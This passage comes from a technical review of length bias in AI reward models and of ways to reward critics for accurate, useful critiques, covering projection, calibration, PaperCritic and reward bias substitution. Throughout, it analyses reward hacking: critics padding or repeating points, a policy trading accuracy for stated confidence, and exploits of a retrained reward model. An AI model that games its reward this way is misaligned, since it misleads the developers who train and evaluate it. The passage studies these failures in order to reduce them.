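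*One Bias After Another* proposes a newer method, which edits what the reward model computes. It works on the model's final internal state, a long list of numbers written as the vector *h*. The researchers look for a direction in this space that separates wordy texts from concise ones and remove it:

1. Collect pairs of correct solutions to the same mathematics questions, one concise and one verbose.
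2. Run each solution through the reward model and record *h* at the last token.
3. Average the vectors for the verbose solutions, subtract the average for the concise ones, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives the direction *p*.
4. For any new text, subtract the part of *h* that lies along *p*, and let the final layer calculate the reward from what remains.

The last step is a projection:

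$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

As a toy example, suppose each solution is represented by two numbers instead of thousands, and the verbose solutions average (3, 2) while the concise ones average (1, 2). The difference is (2, 0), so *p* is (1, 0). If the final layer multiplies the first number by 0.5 and adds the second, the verbose average scores 3.5 and the concise average 2.5. The projection sets the first number to zero, and both score 2. If the final layer instead multiplied the first number by −0.5, the verbose average would score 0.5 and the concise average 1.5 before the projection, and both would again score 2 after it.

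The method can therefore correct a bias in either direction, even if the developer doesn't know which one the model has. A fixed penalty on length would worsen the bias of a reward model that already scores long responses too low.

After the correction, the researchers repeated their test of whether each reward model scores a correct solution above a wrong one. Before the correction, making the correct solution verbose had changed accuracy by 7.5 to 34 percentage points. The table shows the new results.

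| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 45.8% | 46.6% | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 78.9% | 75.9% | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.5% | 81.4% | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.9% | 75.5% | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.3% | 69.8% | −5.5 |

AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose solutions rose by 19 points. DeBERTa's fell by 37 points, which is also the desired result because its original score came from length. Skywork-Llama-8B's improvement was not statistically significant.

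Removing the direction did little damage elsewhere, lowering average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers count this as no meaningful loss, but they set a generous threshold of five points, and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost almost two points.

The correction reduced an unfair penalty on long solutions in the same model, but the model's pooled correlation between reward and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44. A developer who relied on that correlation would wrongly conclude that the correction had failed.

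### Projection compared with calibration

The researchers then compared their method with Huang and colleagues' calibration in best-of-64 selection, using a small Llama model's answers to new AlpacaEval prompts and new mathematics questions. The table gives averages over the five reward models. The correlations are absolute values, calculated within prompts.

| Measure | No correction | Calibration | Projection |
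|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, AlpacaEval | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correlation, mathematics | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Win rate against uncorrected selection, AlpacaEval | – | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Accuracy of the selected answer, mathematics | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Calibration cut the pooled correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04, as intended, but it often overcorrected within prompts. For example, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B went from a slight preference for longer answers (0.09) to a stronger preference for shorter ones (−0.23).

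On the mathematics questions, calibration pushed most of the models towards longer answers. Hard questions probably have longer solutions and lower rewards, so the pooled curve slopes downwards, and subtracting it raises the rewards of long answers relative to short ones. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, the accuracy of the selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The projection's gains are modest. Nearly all the improvement in mathematics came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four models changed by no more than 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval, four reward models picked better answers after the correction, but AllenAI-Llama-8B picked worse ones, which won 46.2% of comparisons against its uncorrected choices.

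One possible reason is that the researchers built a new direction for AlpacaEval by contrasting the two longest with the two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. They did not control for the quality of those answers, so the direction may have included some real content. The projection also assumes that a single direction captures the bias. That was nearly true for AllenAI-Llama-8B, where a simple classifier could no longer tell verbose from concise solutions after the researchers removed one direction. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the classifier still did much better than chance.

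### Using these methods on critiques

None of these papers tests its method on critiques. They use chatbot answers, summaries and mathematics solutions, so a developer training a critic would have to check that the corrections also work on critiques.

The assumption that quality is unrelated to length is especially doubtful for critiques, which get longer when they make more correct points or when the work has more faults. A curve fitted across many papers would treat both effects as bias. Borisov and colleagues avoid a similar problem by counting only the characters beyond a minimal sufficient answer. That works for questions with a one-word answer, but the minimum length of a critique depends on how many faults the work has, which the developer usually doesn't know.

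The projection method needs only matched pairs, and Goldberg and colleagues showed how to make them by padding reviews without changing their points. The choice of padding affects what the method removes. The prompt that produced the verbose mathematics solutions asked for more explanation and additional context, so the direction it removes may represent explanation as much as wordiness. Removing that direction would do little harm when the answer is a number. In a critique, however, the author may need the explanation to fix the fault, and a reward model without that direction might no longer score an explained criticism above a bare one.

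A developer could test a length correction by adding different kinds of text to the same critique and comparing the rewards. If the correction worked, padding would leave the reward unchanged, a correct point or a needed explanation would raise it, and a false point would lower it.

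## Training rewards for critics based on accuracy and usefulness

Developers can reward critics for results that padding is less likely to produce, instead of removing the effect of length from a biased score. Researchers have tried rewarding a critic when its critique improves the work, when its individual points are correct and important, and when its critique helps predict what other reviewers wrote. All three still leave some ways to earn a higher reward by writing more.

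### Rewarding the improvement in the work

The most direct approach is to reward the critic for the quality of the revised work. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for computer programs with a method called CTRL. A language model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the first model revises the program. Training updates only the critic, which receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test for the problem and 0 otherwise.

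During training, the critic writes several critiques of the same program, and CTRL compares their rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for critique *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four critiques leads to a passing program, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful critique gets a value of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, so training makes critiques like the successful one more likely and critiques like the others less likely. If all four succeed or all fail, the critic learns nothing from that program. Comparing critiques of the same program also avoids a problem in Meng and colleagues' web page data, where tasks with more requirements led to longer critiques.

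On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the model solved 7.9% on its first attempt and 8.4% after critiques from an untrained copy of itself. With the trained critic, it solved 11.8% after one revision and 16.2% after five. The models date from 2024, so the gains may be larger or smaller with current ones.

Padding affects this reward only if it changes the revised program, so the critic gains nothing by simply adding text. However, the reward also doesn't train a critic that already writes long critiques to shorten them, unless the extra text misleads the reviser. This is a bigger drawback when people also have to read the critiques.

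### Critics that object too much or too little

Rewarding a critic only for the revision can also leave it bad at judging whether the original work was right. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics to comment on another model's answers to school mathematics questions. When they rewarded the critic for correct revised answers, it became too cautious, helping the other model keep its correct answers but doing little to fix wrong ones.

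Another version of the reward gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.2 for leaving a correct answer correct. This critic fixed more wrong answers but did not reliably protect the correct ones, because the reward encouraged it to object even when an answer was probably right. If an objection is as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one, objecting raises the expected reward whenever the answer has more than a one in six chance of being wrong, since a correction is worth five times as much as an answer kept correct. A critic of longer work would have the same incentive to report faults it considers unlikely, and its critiques would probably get longer.

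Every reward that Xi and colleagues tried made the critic better at recognising either correct answers or wrong ones, but worse at the other. They therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. In the second, it also earns a reward when the revised answer is correct, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic.

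On MATH, a set of harder questions, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 45.7% correctly without a critic, 53.9% with a critic trained by CTRL's method, and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The CTRL critic judged the original answers correctly 71.4% of the time, and the two-stage critic 85.2%. The reward for verdicts has no length bias, because padding a critique can't make a wrong verdict right.

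### Critiques that people like and critiques that help

Yu and colleagues' method, RCO, rewards a critique based on its utility, which is the share of resulting revisions that an AI judge prefers to the original response. For comparison, they also trained critics on an AI judge's choices between pairs of critiques, without considering the revisions.

Human evaluators then compared a critic trained with RCO to three others, using 200 responses. They judged both the critiques and the revisions that followed. The table shows the share of comparisons that RCO won minus the share it lost, in percentage points.

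| RCO compared with | Lead on critiques | Lead on revisions |
|---|---|---|
| The same 8-billion-parameter model before training | 31.0 | 22.5 |
| The same model trained on preferred critiques | 8.5 | 20.5 |
| An untrained 70-billion-parameter model | 50.5 | 19.5 |

Training on preferred critiques closed most of the gap in how much people liked the critiques but almost none of the gap in the revisions. Critics trained this way often gave a more thorough analysis, but their suggestions were vague, and they sometimes criticised the wrong thing. RCO's critiques had more concrete steps for the reviser to follow.

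This finding is about thoroughness rather than word count, so it does not prove that a preference for length caused the problem. It does suggest how such a problem could arise. An AI judge that reads only the critique can see that the analysis is thorough but may not notice that the reviser can't use the advice.

RCO's lead over the critic trained on preferences was largest for revisions of code and mathematics. For dialogue, evaluators slightly preferred the other critic's revisions, but there were only 40 examples.

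### Length bias in scoring the revision

RCO uses an AI judge to compare each revision with the original. If that judge favours longer text, the critic can get a higher reward by prompting a longer revision, even with a three-word critique such as "Add more background". With the illustrative bonus of 0.002 per word used earlier in this report, a revision that grew by 150 words would gain 0.3 without getting any better. Correcting the reward for the critique's length would not fix this.

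Some of RCO's gains can't be due to length, because Yu and colleagues also tested it on questions with known answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, revised answers were correct 58.1% of the time with the untrained 8-billion-parameter critic, 60.8% with the critic trained on preferences and 71.0% with RCO. On MATH, the figures were 25.4%, 21.9% and 32.3%. There is no equivalent check for summaries or dialogue. Changing the AI judge that supplied the reward made little difference unless the judge was much less accurate. However, several judges could share the same length bias.

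Xi and colleagues faced a similar problem when they applied their method to summaries of news articles. A Skywork reward model gave the summaries an average score of 19.7 without a critic and 20.8 with theirs, but they did not report whether the summaries got longer. *One Bias After Another* found that Skywork models undervalued long correct mathematics solutions but tended to give higher scores to longer responses across a wider range of requests. Length bias could therefore have raised or lowered the summaries' scores.

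Measuring refinement gain also takes a lot of computation. Yu and colleagues needed 40 judge comparisons to score four critiques of one response. The results depend on which model makes the revisions.

### Scoring each review point

A developer can avoid revisions altogether by scoring the critique's individual points. Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, did this for reviews of AI research papers. They considered only whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, leaving out its novelty and the clarity of its writing. For a review point to count as good, it has to be:

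- sound, meaning that its premises are correct according to the paper or knowledge of the field
- substantive, meaning that it raises at least a moderate concern that a main claim or its central evidence may not hold.

Suppose a review makes *m* points, of which *g* are good. Earlier reviews of the paper provide a list of *n* known faults, and the new review covers *k* of them. Precision, recall and the reward are then

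$$P=\frac{g}{m},\qquad R=\frac{k}{n},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is close to the lower of the two when they differ greatly. A critic therefore can't make up for very low recall with high precision, or for very low precision with high recall.

For example, a review might make four points, three of them good, and cover three of six known faults. The table shows how different additions would change its reward.

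| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| With four unsound points added | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| With a good point covering a fourth known fault | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| With a good point about an unlisted fault | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| With one good point repeated | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| With 100 words of filler inside one point | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

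The reward discourages only guesses that are unlikely to be right. In this example each good point covers one known fault, so F1 equals $2\times3/(4+6)$, or 0.60. If a new point has a probability *p* of being good and covering another known fault, and would otherwise be wrong, the expected F1 becomes $2(3+p)/(4+6+1)$, which is higher than 0.60 if *p* is more than 0.3. A fixed bonus per point, like the one in CriticGPT's search, does not by itself set such a threshold. However, the F1 threshold is the same for moderate and fatal faults, whereas Trębacz and colleagues' rule for code review comments accounts for how much damage a fault would do.

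### Repeated points and extra words

As the table shows, repeating a good point raises the reward as much as finding a real fault that earlier reviewers missed, because every copy counts toward precision. The benefit is limited, since F1 can't exceed 0.67 while recall stays at 0.50, and covering another known fault raises the reward much more. Still, a critic that has run out of good points can raise its reward by repeating one. Counting the repeat as a bad point would remove this incentive by lowering F1 to 0.55.

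Ryu and colleagues tried a version of the reward that penalises repetition. The critic wrote one point at a time and received 1 for each good point that covered a known fault it hadn't already covered, 0.1 for a good point that wasn't on the list of known faults, and −1 for an unsound or repeated point. This critic reached an F1 of 37.1 out of 100, compared with 45.1 for the one trained on the ordinary F1 reward. But it also had to write its reviews differently, so the result doesn't show that penalising repetition was harmful.

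The formula also ignores the number of words within a point. Adding factual claims is still risky, unlike adding filler that makes none, because the scoring models are told to count the whole point as unsound if any important premise is false. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, a point with five claims passes 77% of the time.

The model that checks whether a point covers a known fault has instructions to ignore length and judge how specific the criticism is. Extra examples or background don't by themselves make a point more specific, so a longer point should do better on this check only if it narrows down the fault.

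PaperCritic's reviews nevertheless got much longer, averaging 620 tokens before reinforcement learning and 1,392 after it, while the number of points rose only from 6.6 to 8.9. The average point therefore grew from about 94 tokens to 157. Some of the added text may be useful, because a point has to be at least as specific as the known fault it covers. Ryu and colleagues did not test how much of it was padding, for example by deleting sentences from the points and rescoring them.

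### PaperCritic compared with larger models

The data cover 989 papers submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2023, with 889 used for training and 100 for testing. Ryu and colleagues gathered 23,215 review points, 62% from human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 judged 27% of all the points both sound and substantive. Its judgements correlated with those of human experts about as well as the experts' judgements correlated with each other (0.62 and 0.60), but this check used only three experts and seven papers.

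They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, first to imitate the good points and later to maximize the F1 reward. The table compares it with much larger models on the 100 test papers. All figures are percentages averaged over papers, so each F1 differs from the harmonic mean of the average precision and recall.

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
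| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.0 | 49.4 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0 | 52.1 | 28.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8 | 44.4 | 25.0 |
| PaperCritic's base model, untrained | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |

PaperCritic's advantage is in precision. Claude Opus 5 covered nearly three-quarters of the known faults, far more than PaperCritic, but most of its points did not meet the standard. An editor who can quickly dismiss weak points might prefer Claude Opus 5's reviews, despite their lower F1.

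PaperCritic's lead over DeepSeek could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 12.6 points. The interval for its lead over Opus 5 only just excludes zero. PaperCritic had also trained for this exact measure, while the larger models only had instructions to write sound and substantive criticisms. The instructions limited each review to eight criticisms and set a target of 100 words per criticism, which matched PaperCritic's average, so its lead does not simply reflect the larger models writing much longer reviews.

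GPT-5.4 both labelled the training data and graded this test. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash graded it, PaperCritic scored 44.4 and the two strongest larger models scored about 33 each, which suggests that PaperCritic's lead did not depend on having GPT-5.4 as the grader. Five of seven human experts preferred PaperCritic's review to DeepSeek's, but a result at least this favourable to PaperCritic would happen 23% of the time if the two were equally good.

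The skill transferred well to papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. On Kim, Yoon and colleagues' benchmark, F1 rose from 22.7 for the base model to 58.7 for PaperCritic. On code review, it rose only from 7.2 to 10.5.

### Removing parts of the reward

Ryu and colleagues also trained critics with one part of the reward missing or changed.

| Reward used in training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
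|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| Without the coverage term | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| Without the soundness term | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| Without the substantiveness term | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
| Precision counts only points that match known faults | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |

Without the coverage term, the reward depends only on precision, so a critic can earn full reward by making one safe point or repeating it. The critic still found about half of the known faults without the soundness term, but only 13% of its points were good. This result supports the earlier concern about checklists that reward a critic for naming faults but don't penalise false accusations.

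The last row is a warning for developers who have a list of known faults but no way to check other points. A correct criticism that isn't on the list counts as a mistake, and the model that looks for matches doesn't check whether the rest of a matching point is true.

Even the full reward changed PaperCritic's writing in ways that may have little to do with finding faults. After reinforcement learning, 72% of its points contained "can you" and 42% contained "but it is unclear that", phrases that were almost absent before. Points with "can you" were sound 15.5 percentage points more often than those without it. Ryu and colleagues did not determine the cause, but it may be that a request for missing evidence contains few claims that could be false. Every paper lacks some experiment, so a critic could keep making such requests, and only the substantiveness score would stop it from making trivial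 ones.

### Rewarding information shared with other reviewers

Another kind of reward depends on how much one review helps to predict another reviewer's review of the same work, so no one has to judge whether a point is correct. This is measured by mutual information, which is zero if the two reviews are unrelated and increases as one becomes more useful for predicting the other.

This reward should resist padding because of the data-processing inequality. Rewriting a review without looking at the paper again can't increase the information it contains about the other review.

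Reviewers can agree about features that have nothing to do with quality. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) illustrates this with students who grade essays. Half of the essays are long and half are short, regardless of quality. Graders always identify an essay's length correctly, its writing style 90% of the time, and its quality 70% of the time. The table shows the mutual information between one grader's report and the report of a peer who covers length, writing style and quality.

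| What the grader reports | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Length only | 0.693 |
| Length and writing style | 0.919 |
| Length, writing style and quality | 0.931 |

A grader who reports only the essay's length gets 74% of the maximum reward, even though length is unrelated to quality in this example. The reward is this high because the graders always agree about length. Assessing quality as well as length and style adds only about 1%, so graders have little incentive to read carefully.

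Kong and Schoenebeck solve this by paying for each kind of information separately:

$$\alpha_L I(X;L)+\alpha_W I(X;W\mid L)+\alpha_Q I(X;Q\mid L,W)$$

*X* is the grader's report, and *L*, *W* and *Q* are what the peer reported about length, writing style and quality. The vertical bar means "given", so the second term counts only the information in the report about the peer's opinion of the writing that can't be inferred from the essay's length. A grader who reports only length gets nothing from the second and third terms, and the designer can set the first weight, $\alpha_L$, close to zero.

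Little information is left for the last term to measure, just 0.0115 for a grader who assessed the quality and 0.0041 for one who only checked the writing. To make careful grading worth the effort in this example, the weight on quality has to be about 424, compared with 0.56 for writing style. That weight would also multiply any error in estimating the last term by about 424.

The example concerns the essay's length, but a review's own length could have a similar effect. If reviewers write more about longer papers, the length of one review helps predict the length of another. A critic could then earn a reward by writing longer reviews of longer papers, unless the developer subtracts the part of the reward that comes from length alone.

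### A limit on the gain from manipulation

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, examine several ways to estimate mutual information between written texts. One of these, GEM, uses a language model to calculate

$$\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y)$$

where *x* is the review being scored and *y* is another reviewer's review of the same paper. The first term is the log-probability that the language model assigns to *y* after reading *x*, and the second is the log-probability without *x*. If reading *x* raises it from −500 to −480, the score is 20.

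TVD-MI, an earlier measure by Robertson and Koyejo, uses an AI judge to decide whether two reviews describe the same paper, then subtracts the judge's answer for a review of an unrelated paper. A review that only named the paper's method might pass this test, which is the same problem as with a critique that reports only an essay's length. With GEM, a developer could reduce this problem by giving the language model the paper's abstract in both calculations, so a review gets no credit for revealing the topic.

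Because these measures only estimate mutual information, the data-processing inequality does not fully protect them. Xu and colleagues derive a limit on how much a reviewer can gain. Suppose the average score is always within ε of the true mutual information, whether or not the reviewer manipulates the text. If *I* is the true value for the original review and *I′* is the value for the manipulated one, then

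$$\text{manipulated score}\;\le\; I'+\varepsilon\;\le\; I+\varepsilon\;\le\;\text{original score}+2\varepsilon$$

If ε is 0.1, for example, padding can raise the average score by at most 0.2.

The limit is useful only if ε is small for every text a manipulator might produce. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong condition, because a measure that works on ordinary reviews can make large errors on unusual ones. A critic in training would probably come to produce such reviews, since training reinforces whatever scores well.

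The middle step also assumes that the manipulator adds nothing from the paper. In the NeurIPS trial, Goldberg and colleagues padded reviews partly by copying in the abstract. A copied abstract can help predict what other reviewers wrote, so it could raise a review's score without improving the criticism, even if mutual information were measured perfectly.

Xu and colleagues tested the measures on seven datasets, three of them from peer review, using six manipulations. One of these, "meaningless elongation", comes from the 2025 paper on GEM and appends the same empty sentences to every text. AI judges agreed best with human ratings but were vulnerable to manipulation, and the measures based on mutual information were more robust.

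The most robust measure, a new one, splits the other reviewer's text into statements and checks which of them the candidate review supports. It then subtracts the candidate's support for statements in a review of an unrelated paper. A generic complaint about missing experiments might match statements in both reviews, so it would add little to the score.

The overall result is weaker evidence about padding than about manipulation in general, because the other five tests change a review's wording or tone. Appending identical sentences is also an easy case, whereas the NeurIPS padding was subtler because much of it restated the review's own content.

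Like PaperCritic's recall term, all of these measures give a critic little or no reward for finding a serious fault that nobody else noticed. Unlike PaperCritic, these measures also don't check whether a criticism is correct, so a mistake that many reviewers make can earn a reward.

### Learning from preferences, human reviews and authors' replies

Most earlier AI reviewers learned from complete human reviews. For example, ReviewRL (Zeng et al., 2025) rewards reviews that compare well with human ones and give the paper a similar overall score. Ryu and colleagues trained a critic on a similar preference reward, worth 1 for beating a set of human review points, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

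To limit length bias, the AI judge was instructed not to prefer longer text, and it compared each review with an equal number of points made by humans. The critic's reviews averaged 506 tokens after reinforcement learning, down from 620 before, so rewarding a review as a whole does not always make it longer.

But its F1 was at most 23.7, about half of PaperCritic's. One possible reason is that a critic's points competed against an equal number of human ones, so it gained no clear advantage by covering more faults. A win or loss also doesn't show which of the critic's points were wrong.

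Rewarding a critic for using the same words as good reference reviews did no better than 23.7 either. A critic trained to imitate human reviews may also learn their mistakes. People wrote 62% of the points in PaperCritic's data but 81% of those that GPT-5.4 judged unsound. That difference may be exaggerated, because another OpenAI model wrote the AI points.

GoodPoint, by Mun and colleagues (2026), instead uses authors' replies as quality labels to train a model that gives feedback on papers. An author's agreement that a criticism is right is evidence about its content, and padding the criticism seems unlikely to make the author agree. However, Ryu and colleagues consider authors' replies unreliable as labels. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews much higher when the reviews recommended accepting their papers, and authors' replies may be biased in the same way.

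Replies are also hard to use in reinforcement learning because no author has answered the critiques the model writes during training. A developer could train another model to predict the replies, but that model could learn its own length bias.

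## What a trained model does after length is penalised

The test of a length correction is how a policy behaves after training on the corrected reward. The policy might write less but be no better, because training has pushed it towards another feature that the reward overvalues. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, names this problem and combines a theory of it with a training experiment.

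### How a correction can move a bias

Lamparth and colleagues treat a reward as a weighted sum of measurable features plus a remainder:

$$r=g_1\phi_1+g_2\phi_2+\dots+r_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $\phi_1$ might be a text's length and $\phi_2$ how confident it sounds. The weights come from a regression on a fixed set of test texts. The simplest correction subtracts $g_1\phi_1$ from the reward. If the developer repeats the regression on the same texts, the weight on length is exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. The arithmetic guarantees this result for any reward, so it doesn't show that the correction worked.

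Training against a length-corrected reward changes the policy's outputs, which may stop resembling the texts used to test the reward. The corrected reward still gives higher scores to text that sounds confident. A policy can therefore raise its score by dropping caveats, even correct ones, because this makes the text shorter and can make it sound more confident.

Some evidence supports these links. Leng and colleagues (2025), whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, found that reward models score the same response higher when it states higher confidence. Language models also tend to write more when they are uncertain.

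Length may be linked to flattery too. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for differences between posts and between models. This is only a correlation, and when the models gave a simple verdict on the same posts, that verdict was not reliably linked to the length of their responses.

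### A training experiment with a length penalty

To see what happens in training, Lamparth and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot model. The reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the recent reward models discussed earlier, minus a fixed penalty:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in }y}{100}$$

They trained four policies with different random seeds at each of three values of λ: 0, 4 and 8. They then tested the policies on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each trivia question, the policy wrote an answer in its own words, along with the probability that the answer was right.

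| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Free-form accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The stronger penalty shortened answers by a sixth without reducing multiple-choice accuracy. But free-form accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while stated confidence rose by 4, and confidence became less reliable as a sign of which answers were right. At λ = 4, accuracy also fell and confidence also rose, but these changes could be due to chance.

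In runs with the same prompts, reward model and number of steps but no length penalty, accuracy and confidence barely changed. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward therefore does not by itself explain the changes seen with the penalty.

The experiment gives weaker support to the idea that the policy swapped length for confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but almost four-fifths of that growth came from the fall in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward for sounding confident caused the change. They also did not measure whether the penalised policies refused to answer more often, although they consider this unlikely. It would help to train a policy on the length penalty alone, with no reward model. If its accuracy fell just as far, the pressure to be brief would be enough to explain the drop.

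The penalties were also stronger than necessary. Training without one lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers capped them at 256 tokens during training. Both penalties made the answers shorter than the original model's, and the reward model already scored long, correct mathematics solutions too low. The experiment therefore shows that an excessive penalty can cause harm that a multiple-choice test does not detect, but a carefully estimated correction might not.

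The size of the harm is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for free-form accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, which suggests that the four policies differed considerably.

### Other training runs

Two other studies found that blocking one way of exploiting a reward led to another. Lamparth and colleagues report that Miao and colleagues (2025) trained policies with the same kind of length penalty and a different reward model. Late in training, GPT-4 preferred the policies' answers less often, and the remaining problem was overly cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not compare refusal rates with and without the penalty.

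*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tried to repair the reward model itself. After a first training run revealed several exploits, the researchers paired high-scoring responses without any of them with responses that contained at least one, and trained a new reward model to prefer the exploit-free responses. A policy trained on the new model still learned to exploit it. The policy's rewards kept rising while its scores on a separate benchmark rose and then fell, and most of the exploits differed from those in the first run.

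A length penalty can work better when it applies only to correct answers. The blog post *side effects of length penalty in rl*, by Luc Feron and a co-author, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems with the reward

$$R=\text{accuracy}\times\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the answer, including its reasoning, is longer than the average correct answer to the same problem. With α at 0.4, a correct answer of average length scores 0.8, one that is a standard deviation shorter scores 0.89, and even an extremely long one scores at least 0.6. A wrong answer scores 0, however short it is.

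The model kept its accuracy on a mathematics competition, and a test on real conversations showed no change in how often it made things up. When a hint in the question changed its answer, the model was also more likely to acknowledge in its reasoning that it had relied on the hint.

But the penalised model also started taking shortcuts. In one test, the models had to count the errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one misspelt word. The original model checked every word and was right 94% of the time. The penalised model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once and reported no errors. Asking it to work step by step brought back the word-by-word method. Each model made about 100 attempts, so the drop is suggestive rather than conclusive.

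### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality rose or fell, and whether the policies differ in any other feature irrelevant to quality.

| True quality | Other irrelevant features unchanged | Another irrelevant feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
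| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

They classify the result at λ = 8 as substitution because accuracy fell and confidence rose. This classification depends on treating confidence as irrelevant to quality. But in the runs with no penalty, a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one 72% of the time, so confidence did carry some information. Someone who counted confidence as a relevant feature would call the result overcorrection. The policy is worse under either label, but the label affects what a developer should fix.

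The outcome can also depend on the data the developer used to estimate the length correction. A correction fitted to people's choices may differ from one fitted to an AI judge's, and one may succeed where the other fails.

### Why a fixed test set can't distinguish them

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed test set can always distinguish success from a side effect, substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every text in the set. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy, with the same test set, reward, correction and definition of quality.

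The proof uses three abstract features, which we can think of as length, confidence and correctness. The reward is their sum, and true quality is correctness alone. The features are uncorrelated in the test set, so the correction removes length from the reward and leaves confidence plus correctness.

In the starting policy's outputs, however, length may be correlated with the other two features. The known solution to the training objective multiplies the starting policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the features are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and ρ is the correlation between length and correctness, the trained policy's average correctness is

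$$\frac{1+\rho}{\beta}\ \text{before the correction},\qquad \frac{1}{\beta}\ \text{after it}$$

The extra ρ appears because rewarding length also selects for anything that tends to accompany it. Removing the reward for length therefore changes correctness by −ρ/β, and the same calculation applies to confidence. The table shows the four cases with β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
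|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every score on the test set is identical in all four cases, because nothing in the test set has changed.

The third row is an odd example of substitution because confidence falls. The definition includes changes in either direction, so it covers cases where the policy exploits the second feature less than before. But the theorem doesn't depend on confidence falling. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5, correctness would still fall, and the test scores would still be the same.

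The theorem shows that these cases can exist, not that they are common. Test scores can still be useful. Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with varying numbers of wrong labels. Their accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-N worked and 0.61 with how well policy training worked.

The proof also requires the test texts to differ from the starting policy's outputs. If the developer draws the test texts from that policy and knows β, reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives an estimate of what the trained policy will do. This estimate is unreliable if training favours texts that the starting policy rarely writes.

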